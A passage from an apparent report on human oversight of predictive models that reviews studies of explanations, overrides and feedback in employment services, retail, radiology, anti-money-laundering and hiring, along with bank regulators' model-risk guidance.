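Most of this evidence comes from online participants who had nothing at stake. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on counsellors doing their normal work at a public employment service in the European Union. The counsellors have to judge whether each newly registered person is likely to stay unemployed for a year or more. The researchers gave them a boosted-tree model that rated this risk as low, medium or high.

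The experiment ran at six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. All counsellors saw the model's rating and its risk score. The 79 counsellors at three of the centres also saw the six most important facts according to SHAP, while the 77 at the other three did not. Counsellors could keep the rating or replace it with their own, and they recorded how confident they were. In December 2021 the researchers checked who had remained unemployed.

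They expected trouble where an explanation contradicted what counsellors already believed. To find such a case, they compared the patterns in the model's ratings with the changes counsellors made at the centres without explanations. The clearest conflict was over college education. The model tended to rate graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower those ratings.

Wan and colleagues then examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated as high risk. When college education was not among the six facts, counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without. When it was among them, the gap grew by another 10.4 points, to 13.9. (For the centres without explanations, the researchers worked out which facts the software would have displayed.)

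The coefficients also imply that the gap was about 19 points when counsellors changed the model's rating and about 7 when they kept it. This comparison is less reliable because the explanation may have influenced which ratings they changed. Seeing college education in the explanation made counsellors more confident when they kept the rating, but not when they changed it.

Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to the one fact that counsellors disagreed with, and away from the rest of the file. A counsellor who reads that a degree raises the risk may decide that the model is wrong and lower the rating. But the attribution does not mean that degrees cause unemployment. Even if graduates in general find work easily, those who register at a job centre could face a harder search. The counsellors had an information session before the experiment, but they did not learn why the model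 had found this pattern. They also got no feedback on how their cases turned out, so they could not discover that they were wrong about graduates.

A serious weakness of the experiment is that the researchers assigned whole job centres to each condition rather than individual counsellors. With only three centres on each side, a difference in management or the local job market could explain the general gap of 3.5 points. Such a difference is less likely to explain the extra 10.4 points, because that figure compares the gap for two kinds of case at the same centres. The centres could still have differed in how well they judged graduates in particular. The researchers report no adjustment for the small number of centres, so the uncertainty is probably greater than their significance tests suggest. The pandemic also began partway through the experiment and may have changed who found work.

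Disagreement between an expert and a model isn't always harmful. Wan and colleagues point out that counsellors' beliefs could sometimes reflect knowledge the model lacks, in which case drawing attention to the conflict might improve decisions. They also think an organisation can't tell in advance whether this will help or harm decisions. The organisation can look for conflicts, as they did, by checking in which kinds of case staff most often overrule the model. It can then check how those cases turned out before deciding whether to retrain the model or brief the staff.

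### Overruling a readable model at Tapestry

The employment service added explanations to an opaque model, while the fashion company Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, compared an opaque model with a readable one. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied the Tapestry employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store.

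*Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Brown, describes a comparison of how employees responded to recommendations from two models. For half of the decisions, the recommendations came from a readable model, a weighted average of the store's sales over the previous three weeks. For the other half, they came from an opaque machine learning model that used sixteen weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays. Employees accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often. Where the two models performed similarly, overruling the readable one led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

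To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the readable model recommended something surprising, employees came up with a story about how it had gone wrong and corrected the recommendation. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting" because employees believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did. With the opaque model, employees couldn't see enough of how it worked to come up with such a story.

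The models differed in more than readability, however. Employees knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them. DeStefano and colleagues attribute its higher acceptance to the combination of its opacity and their colleagues' involvement. The experiment can't separate the two, so it doesn't show that employees would have overruled a readable model that their colleagues had helped to build. The opaque model also used more information. An employee who knew about a coming promotion had a good reason to correct the readable model's three-week average, which ignored it, even if such corrections did more harm than good overall.

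The result is a problem for one of Rudin's arguments for readable models, that people can see what the model leaves out and allow for it. Employees at Tapestry could see what was missing but were not good at judging how much it mattered. This gives a lender reason to measure whether overruling the model improves results, and perhaps to ask officers for a specific fact the model lacks before they overrule it. It is a weak reason to buy an opaque model, since the same employees might have accepted that model's mistakes just as readily.

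### Where explanations have helped

Explanations have a better record of helping people learn than of helping them decide whether to accept a recommendation. The pension experiment is one example. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes another, in which Warren and colleagues taught people to judge blood alcohol levels from facts about a drinker. People who had practised with counterfactual explanations got 63.6% of new cases right, compared with 59.0% for those who had practised without explanations. A bank could use explanations in the same way to train new loan officers, as long as the model is accurate enough to learn from.

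Explanations can also help experts improve the model. Kenny and colleagues report a study by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals corrected a model's training data and retrained the model. One group saw charts of the data and its quality problems, another saw the model's most important inputs and rules, and a third saw both. The group that saw both improved the model's accuracy the most. Every group saw explanations, so the study shows which explanation worked best for this task but not how much explanations help.

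Explanations are more promising as decision aids in image inspection. Truss and colleagues' study used circuit-board charts that highlighted possible faults and had reportedly made inspectors more accurate. Haag cites an experiment by Herm on medical images in which people performed better and with less mental effort when given explanations of why a model chose an answer than when given more elaborate ones. Explanations probably help more with images because an inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see whether there is a fault. A loan officer who reads that a missed payment added 15 points can't check in the same way whether the applicant will default.

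Understanding what kind of advice they are getting also seems to help people decide. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to hire applicants, using recommendations together with information that the algorithm did not have. 585 participants correctly answered every question about how the recommendations worked, and 376 got at least one wrong. Both groups did equally well with ordinary predictions. Some participants instead received recommendations designed to complement their own information, and only those who had answered every question correctly did better with these. The experiment did not control who understood the recommendations, so those participants may simply have been more attentive. But the result fits the idea that people need to know what a model was built to do in order to know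 when to overrule it, and a chart about one applicant doesn't convey that.

### Running a test with an organisation's own staff

These results vary too much for an organisation to assume that its own explanations will help, so it has to test them. Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to try language models as stand-ins. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 language models adapted versions of five experiments that others had run on people. They tested only whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people did, and did not expect the scores to match.

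All the models tended to agree with the human rankings overall, but the results were shakier on individual tasks. In the version of the healthcare study, 12 of the 14 leaned the right way, but for only five was the agreement clear enough to rule out chance. The simulation is sure to rank two explanations correctly if

**|error for A − error for B| < |people's score with A − people's score with B|**

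where the error is the gap between the simulated score and the real one. Suppose people get 78% right with explanation A and 76% with B, and a language model playing their part gets 90% and 91%. Its errors are 12 and 15 points. They differ by three points while the human scores differ by two, and the simulation ranks B first. Since Haag found that explanations usually change accuracy very little, a simulation could easily get the order wrong. Kenny and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to tests on people, and an organisation might reasonably use it to discard the worst of many designs.

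Testing staff requires cases in which the model is known to be wrong, and these are hard to identify in lending. If the invented lender's model gives an applicant a 12% risk and the applicant defaults, the model may still have been right, because about one in eight such borrowers can be expected to default. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can avoid both problems by planting mistakes in the data. For example, the data might record a missed payment for the applicant at 32%, while a bank statement in the file shows that the payment arrived on time. The correct risk is 12%, and an officer who notices the statement should approve the loan.

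The lender could run the test like this:

1. Collect past files and plant a mistake in some of them, but not so many that officers become suspicious of everything.
2. Assign officers at random to see either the model's output alone or the output with an explanation. Add a group with no model to find out whether the model itself helps.
3. Have everyone decide the same files under normal time pressure. Ask for a provisional decision first only if officers will also do this in their daily work, because the apartment experiments suggest that it can change how well people catch mistakes.
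4. Count how often each group follows right advice and wrong advice, and report the two separately.

Separate counts also reduce the number of decisions the test needs. Suppose the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise in overreliance from 70% to 90%, each group has to make about 60 decisions on files where the model is wrong. Detecting a rise in overall accuracy from 78% to 80% would take about 6,500 decisions per group. Both figures assume the decisions are independent. One officer's decisions tend to resemble each other, so 60 decisions from 20 officers are much better evidence than 60 from two.

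## Organising expert review and management oversight

An explanation that does well in a test can still fail in daily work if staff see it at the wrong moment or on the wrong cases. A lender, for example, has to decide when its loan officers see the model's output and which applications they review. Its managers also need a way to check whether the officers' corrections improve on the model's recommendations.

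### When experts see the advice, and on which cases

The easiest arrangement is to have officers record a provisional decision before they see the model's. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who could not, but this did not happen when they gave their own estimate first. Recording a decision takes time on every file, and some officers may become too attached to their first answer. But it also gives the lender a record it would otherwise lack of how well officers decide without the model.

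A lender could also display how sure the model is, so that officers know when to rely on their own judgment. The evidence that this helps is poor. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses 74 studies of people working with AI from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. That meta-analysis found that neither the AI's stated confidence nor its explanations led people and AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. The lender would also have to explain what its number means. A risk of 32% means that about a third of such applicants would default, but it doesn't show whether the model learned this from thousands of similar borrowers or from five.

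Another option is to let software handle some cases alone and send the rest to people. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* reports that the medical researchers Rajpurkar and Topol want to separate the roles of radiologists and AI because radiologists often struggle to know when to trust AI. In one version, described in Radiology Today, AI would handle certain categories of case independently. These are proposals, and nobody has yet shown that patients would do better.

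A European bank has tried something similar in its checks for money laundering. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, studied the project through observation and 23 interviews. The bank runs transactions through 70 to 100 fixed rules, which raise alerts for investigators. Across the industry, more than 90% of such alerts are false alarms. The bank's model, a large collection of decision trees, scored alerts from some of the simpler rules from 1 to 100 according to how unusual they were. The bank then tested two ways of using the scores:

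- The software closed the lowest-scoring alerts, so investigators never saw them, and a dedicated team checked the closures. This reduced the investigators' workload by about 20%.
- The software closed nothing. Planners used the scores to decide which alerts to hand out first, and investigators could see the scores too.

Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that the explanations people need depend on who is liable for the result, and liability differs between the two set-ups. When the software closes an alert, no investigator has to justify the decision, so an explanation mainly helps whoever must defend the closure to an auditor. An investigator who sees a high score still has to judge the case, and Gerlings and Constantiou think an explanation in terms of the case might make that judgment less biased.

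Banks can easily count the time a model saves but not the money laundering it misses, because they rarely learn what came of the reports they file. One investigator worried most about having to reopen alerts that the model had closed. The team that checks closures therefore needs a large enough sample to find rare mistakes. If 1% of closures are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake.

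A lender that sent officers only the applications near its cut-off would miss mistakes in the data. The applicant at 32% is far above the 20% limit, so the lender would refuse the loan without review even if a bank statement in the file showed that the "missed" payment had arrived on time. Officers should also review files with conflicting documents, applications from people unlike those in the training data, any result an applicant objects to, and a random sample of the rest.

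### Telling experts how their cases turned out

Officers who never learn what happened to their cases can't find out when to trust the model. The employment counsellors in Wan and colleagues' experiment had this problem, as do participants in most research. In the typical study that Berger and colleagues examined, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any such feedback.

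Berger and colleagues measured what researchers call synergy, which is how much better people with AI do than whichever of the two does better alone. In the earlier 100-case example, experts with a model's help made 78 correct decisions and the model alone would have made 80, so the synergy was negative. These are their estimates, in standard deviations:

| Type of study | Comparisons | Synergy | 95% range |
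|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

If scores on 100 cases have a standard deviation of 8, people given explanations but no feedback made about 2.5 fewer correct decisions than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. People given both explanations and feedback made about 2.4 more, although the range for that estimate includes zero. The estimated difference between these two groups of studies was 0.60 standard deviations, with a range of 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

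A negative figure here means that people with an explained model did worse than they or the model would have done alone, not that the explanations made them worse. Haag's meta-analysis compared people who had the same model with and without explanations, and found that explanations helped slightly.

The evidence for feedback is promising but weak. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways, and the most encouraging row is based on only 24 comparisons. Berger and colleagues checked whether other features of the studies explained the pattern and found that its direction stayed the same. In three studies that had recorded each decision, they also found that participants gradually learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, as long as they had informative signals to learn from.

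This kind of learning is difficult in lending. A borrower may take a year to default, and a single default doesn't show that the model was wrong. The lender never finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

A lender can shorten the feedback delay by having officers practise on old files and showing them the outcome straight after each decision. Single cases can mislead, so the lender can also show officers the default rate among similar borrowers. Neither method helps with refused applicants, whose outcomes remain unknown unless the lender approves a few of them at random and accepts the losses.

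### How predictions changed caseworkers' priorities

Staff can also respond to a score in ways nobody intended. The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg tested a model that predicted how long newly registered people would take to find work. The service wanted caseworkers to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed 3,183 cases from October 2013 to February 2014, handled by 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting, the caseworker recorded an estimate of how long the person would be unemployed. The software then displayed its own prediction in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

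The caseworkers gave extra attention to the people who seemed to need it least. When the model predicted 90 days or less, displaying the prediction raised the share of people who had a second meeting within 30 days by about six percentage points, but there was no such increase for people with long predictions. Among people with short predictions, the share who had left unemployment for a job within three months was also about seven points higher when the prediction was displayed, with no sign of lower pay afterwards. The twelve-month estimates are too uncertain to show whether this difference lasted.

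Showing the prediction raised early second meetings by only one point on average across all cases, which could be chance, so a manager who checked only the average would not have noticed an effect.

Arni and Körtner think that caseworkers were protecting their reputations. Supervisors regularly discuss results with them, and without a prediction it is hard to tell a slow caseworker from a difficult case. If the model predicted a quick return to work and the person is still unemployed months later, the caseworker looks responsible. In their model of this pressure, the caseworker has to shorten the case by at least

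**1 − (time the supervisor allows ÷ time the caseworker expects)**

Suppose the supervisor allows exactly the predicted time, and the caseworker expects a case to take 80 days. If the prediction is 60 days, the caseworker has to shorten the case by a quarter to avoid blame. If the prediction is 120 days, no extra effort is necessary. But if the caseworker expects 240 days and the prediction is 60, the caseworker would have to cut the time by three quarters, which may seem hopeless. The pressure should therefore be strongest when both the model and the caseworker expect a short case. The data fit this, as the coefficients imply that early second meetings rose by about 13 points in those cases.

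The experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so this interpretation is plausible but untested. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which suggests that a simple preference for easy cases is not the explanation.

The predictions were also poor. They explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. When the model predicted 100 more days for one person than another, the real difference averaged only about four days. When caseworkers predicted the same gap, it averaged 33. The canton could make this comparison because caseworkers had recorded their own estimates first. Early on, most caseworkers refused to fill in the questionnaire that collected the model's inputs, until supervisors made it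 all but compulsory.

An organisation that introduces a score should tell staff what to do differently when it is high or low, then track how often they do it. If supervisors can see the score, staff also need to know whether it will affect how the organisation judges their work.

### Reconciling a model's result with an expert's own

Experts need a way to handle results they disagree with. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose lung and breast cancer and estimate bone age. The tools often contradicted a radiologist's first reading without showing why, which made radiologists in all three departments less certain.

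Only the lung cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results to improve their own judgments. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's result to what they knew and reconciling the two. In the other departments, radiologists either ignored the tool or accepted its result without much thought.

The three departments had different tools and tasks, so the same practices might not have worked in all of them. An ethnography like this is also better evidence of how radiologists worked than of how often they were right. It does show that careful review takes time, which these radiologists were short of. If a loan officer decides 30 files a day and disagrees with the model on six, spending ten extra minutes on each of those six adds an hour to the day. An employer that doesn't allow for that hour should expect officers to ignore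 the model's output or simply accept it.

Colleagues can make an opaque model easier to accept, as they seem to have done at Tapestry, but relying on them to interpret the model has its own risks. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police's use of an algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers translated its predictions for police managers. At first they passed the predictions on, then they began to interpret them, and eventually they replaced them with their own judgments. The managers depended on these officers, who could not see how the algorithm worked either.

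A manager who sees only a colleague's version of a model's prediction may believe she is following the model when she is following the colleague. The colleague could well be right, but tests of the model's accuracy no longer apply to the advice she receives. One simple safeguard is to show managers the original prediction next to the colleague's version and keep a record of both.

### Inventories, owners and override records

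Managers can't oversee models they don't know about, so their work starts with an inventory. OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, lists the information that a financial institution should keep about each model. For the invented lender, the main entries might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Recommending approval or refusal of personal loans |
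| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Developer | In-house data science team |
| Reviewer and approver | Model validation team; chief risk officer |
| Risk rating | High |
| Known limits | No information about why an applicant missed a payment |
| Version and data | Version 3, trained on loans from 2021 to 2024 |
| Last and next review | March 2026; March 2027 |
| Monitoring | Quarterly comparison of predictions with defaults; no current problems |

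OSFI allows the owner to be a unit or an individual. A named person seems better, because a committee can leave a problem to its next meeting. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, proposes testing whether a bank that uses AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can name the individual accountable for each one "without making a phone call first". *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board also consider responsibility for the whole system more important than having a person involved in each decision.

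The reviewer should be independent of the people who built the model. US regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge". According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the head of the development team lacks that standing.

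Before launch, validators check whether the model's design makes sense and whether its predictions match real outcomes. Monitoring repeats the second check as conditions change. If 1,000 borrowers each have a predicted default risk of 12% and default independently of one another, about 120 should default. If 160 did, that would be far too many to attribute to chance, and the model's owner would have to find out whether the economy, the applicants or the data had changed.

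Each time an officer overrules the model, the lender should also record the model's recommendation, the officer's provisional and final decisions, the specific fact behind the disagreement and, later, the outcome. Suppose officers approve 50 applicants whom the model gives a 30% chance of defaulting. If the officers have no useful extra information, about 15 will default. If only six default, the officers probably have useful information that the model lacks, because so few defaults would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The approvals also made sense for the lender, because the 12% default rate is well under its 20% limit.

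OSFI lists "excessive overrides" as a possible reason to retire a model. Managers should first check whether the overrides led to better outcomes, because Tapestry's employees often overruled a readable model and the company did worse as a result. Very few overrides can also be a warning sign, since officers may have stopped checking the model's output.

Purchased models need the same oversight as internal ones, but banks have less information about them. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to compare its predictions with outcomes. A bank can compare predictions with outcomes using its own records. For the rest, it depends on contractual rights to the supplier's evidence, and negotiating those rights will take work. The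 lawyer Barry Sookman warns in *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions* that the Canadian guideline further complicates supplier contracts that are already complicated.

### Whether validation matters more than explanation

A manager with a limited budget may have to choose between testing a model more thoroughly and explaining it better. Some of the strongest arguments for testing come from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and trials later showed that they were useless or harmful. London concludes that patients benefit more from evidence that a system works than from an explanation of how it works.

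*The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are a poor guide to individual decisions. A heat map on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but not what the model detected there or whether the model was right to treat it as disease. Doctors have to work out the rest themselves, and may assume that the model found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, and see explanations as more useful to developers and auditors.

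The Fribourg case mainly supports continued testing, although it could also be cited to object that validation only measures performance on past data. The model's average errors in the training data ranged from 58 to 93 days across its sub-models, and it then proved nearly useless in the field. The canton discovered this by comparing predictions with outcomes.

Explanations can sometimes reveal a problem earlier than outcomes do. Suppose a credit agency starts to record payments that are one day late as missed. The lender would have to wait a year to see the effect on defaults, but within days it would see "missed payment" given as a reason for many more refusals. It could also detect the change without explanations, by counting how many applicants have a missed payment on file.

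The reply about individual mistakes is stronger. Suppose validation shows that exactly 32% of borrowers with high debt, a missed payment and a new job default. The model is right about that group but wrong about the applicant whose payment was recorded as missed but arrived on time, and whose real risk is 12%. Testing on groups would not reveal this error, but an officer who knows that the missed payment made the difference has a reason to check it.

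*Critical Engagement* (2025) makes a related case for transparency in medicine. It argues that doctors who can follow a model's reasoning can decide whether to keep or change their own judgment, and that doing so improves their practice. The lung cancer radiologists tried to do this, although they were not shown the tool's reasoning.

The lender should fund validation first, because an explanation can't fix a model that predicts badly. The rest of the budget is best spent on explanations that point staff to facts they can check. The lender should still test whether these explanations help its officers catch mistakes.

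### What bank supervisors ask for

Supervisors in the United States and Canada have recently updated their guidance on models, and they differ in how much they ask about explanation. The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance SR 11-7. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new guidance defines "model" more narrowly and also replaces a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

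SR 26-2 calls for very little explanation. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, noting that they may be more practical than examining a model's theory when a bank assesses whether the design is sound. It also gives comparison with other models as an option. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act on legal violations or unsafe practices. Duties to explain a refusal to an applicant come from other laws.

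The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents, because they are new and changing fast. It leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them through their own risk management.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that supervises national banks, has since addressed part of this subject in *Super Intelligence* (2026), published as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November. The title is misleading to anyone outside the US government. In the accompanying framework, the OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and advancing capabilities, and cites a presidential order from September. The framework is for the OCC's own examiners and applies mainly to generative AI and agents.

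Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes explainability as one of several factors that a bank could consider when it rates the risk of a particular use, along with the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. According to the framework, opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a breach of the law, but the bank's legal duties stay the same. The framework sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks.

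Canada's guideline asks for more. OSFI published E-23 on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. In the letter accompanying OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, the regulator reports that it added guidance on explainability because institutions and others had asked for it. The guideline brings explanation into several stages of a model's life:

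- When proposing an AI model, the owner should consider how explainable it needs to be, and whether an opaque one needs other controls.
- During development, the institution should set explainability requirements. These can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the effect on customers.
- An independent review may evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.
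- Before launch, staff should revisit the requirements and give the explanations to the people who need them.

E-23 doesn't specify a method or a minimum standard, so an institution could set itself a low one. OSFI's *Backgrounder* adds that the guideline prohibits no type of model and applies regardless of the technology. A Canadian bank that wants to use a language model to assess loan applications will therefore have to consider beforehand how explainable the model needs to be. SR 26-2 doesn't cover a US bank's use of a language model for the same purpose, and if the OCC supervises the bank, an examiner may or may not ask about explainability.

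## What goes wrong when recruiters cannot follow the model

An employer that screens applicants with a model is unlikely to discover the model's mistakes. Like a lender, it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. The recruiter often sees only the applications the model selects, and can't tell what criteria it used.

### One application through a screening system

Suppose a woman applied in 2021 for a financial analyst job at a company that used the screening supplier pymetrics. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses the supplier's records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, describes how the system worked. She played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turned her results into a score between 0 and 1.

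The recruiter could easily misunderstand what that score meant. To train the model, pymetrics compared the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the same role with those of random people from its database. The score showed how much the applicant played like current staff, not how well she would do the job. Even if the employer chose its best analysts as examples, pymetrics compared them with random people rather than with bad analysts.

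A model can also pick up an applicant's sex, race or age from résumé details such as a first name, a softball team or a graduation year, even when these traits are not inputs. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening model because of this problem. Reuters reported in 2018 that the model had learned from ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers made it ignore the terms they had noticed, but could not be sure that it would not penalize others. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an audit in which language models preferred résumés with names associated with white people over those with names associated with Black people in 85% of tests.

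Pymetrics assesses applicants with games, which contain no names, and it tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues still found that many of its models recommended Black and Asian applicants much less often than others. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers do not yet know why.

The cut-off hides more information. The system recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, so someone at 0.49 got the same "do not recommend" as someone at 0.01. Some employers saw three colours or five bands instead. Each job attracted about 2,400 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat the 42% without a recommendation as rejected.

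Other systems give recruiters a ranked list, which shows the order of the candidates but not how far apart their scores are. The first and thirtieth candidates might have almost the same score. A recruiter who opens only the first 20 files has in effect set a second cut-off, probably without realizing it.

The applicant's results could also affect her applications to other employers. The supplier kept them for 330 days and reused them when she applied elsewhere, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that 10% of people who applied for four jobs were rejected for all of them. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the figure would be about 3%. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, each person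 who had been rejected for all four jobs was recommended by at least one model. But a recruiter at one company could not know that the others were rejecting the same people.

### Whether recruiters catch the model's mistakes

Many employers rely on recruiters to correct a model's mistakes. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether recruiters become less careful as the model gets better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 résumés for a software engineering job. They had to select everyone whose mathematical ability was above a threshold, and more accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus. The résumés were based on people who had taken a mathematics test in an OECD survey, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers.

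Recruiters worked alone or with one of three models, which Dell'Acqua assigned at random. They knew how accurate their model was. After 12 practice résumés with feedback, they judged 32 more without it. These are the results for the 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check:

| Model | Model's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Recruiters' score out of 10 | Seconds per résumé |
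|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 7.1 | 20 |
| Worse | 75% | 75% | 7.4 | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 7.8 | 19 |

The score out of 10 also counts how confident recruiters were, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.

Dell'Acqua explains the pattern with a simple model of effort. Let P be the chance that a candidate is good, given the model's advice, and C the cost of checking, as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. A recruiter checks only if

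**C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C**

If C is 0.2, a recommendation that is 75% likely to be right is worth checking, but one that is 85% likely is not. If checking always reveals the truth, recruiters with the less accurate model make no mistakes, while those with the more accurate model are wrong 15% of the time.

The experiment supports this only in part. Recruiters with the worse model spent about 50% longer on each résumé, but they did not open significantly more sections of it. The one-point difference in accuracy between the worse and better models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference in the score out of 10 is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

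Inattention also can't be the whole explanation. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better model, but they were right only 74% of the time. They must have overruled it fairly often, and been wrong more often than right when they did. They knew that the model's mistakes were mostly on close calls, but they didn't know which candidates were close calls.

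An employer should not conclude that it needs a worse model. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, which looks back at the experiment, suggests marking borderline cases or asking recruiters for their own view first. An employer could also design the advice for the cases where people need it. In the simulated hiring task in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, people did best with an algorithm that assumed they would follow it only when unsure. With it, they outperformed both people without an algorithm and the best algorithm alone.

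### Following biased recommendations

Recruiters are also supposed to stop a model from discriminating. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 online participants in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Two qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as indicated by their names and student societies. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

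The researchers simulated the AI recommendations and varied how strongly they favoured one group. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés. The table shows how often the recommendations and the participants favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner:

| Bias in the recommendations | Recommendations favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
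|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | 49% |
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no preference when they decided on their own, but they reproduced a moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted a severe one only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them, and hiring experience did not appear to help.

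The participants were not professional recruiters, and the study's design made it easy to accept the AI's advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker without choosing a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw only one set of recommendations at each level of bias, so they had almost no chance to notice a pattern.

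Real recruiters see more cases but may have the same difficulty. Recommending two white candidates for one job is not evidence of bias, and a recruiter who looks at one shortlist at a time may never see the pattern across hundreds. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with this problem. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand shifted choices by up to 13%, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. An employer would do better to count who gets through than to rely on such a test.

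### Involving recruiters when building the model

Recruiters may be able to contribute more before a model is finished than when they review its recommendations. For *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2021) spent two years observing developers building a hiring model for a large international organisation. The developers intended to keep the hiring experts out of the process, because they expected to learn from the data who was suitable, without the experts' preconceptions.

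They ended up combining machine learning with the experts' knowledge. Working on the system made both sides reconsider how they judged candidates, and each learned from the other. The study covered only one organisation and does not show that the combined approach selected better employees.

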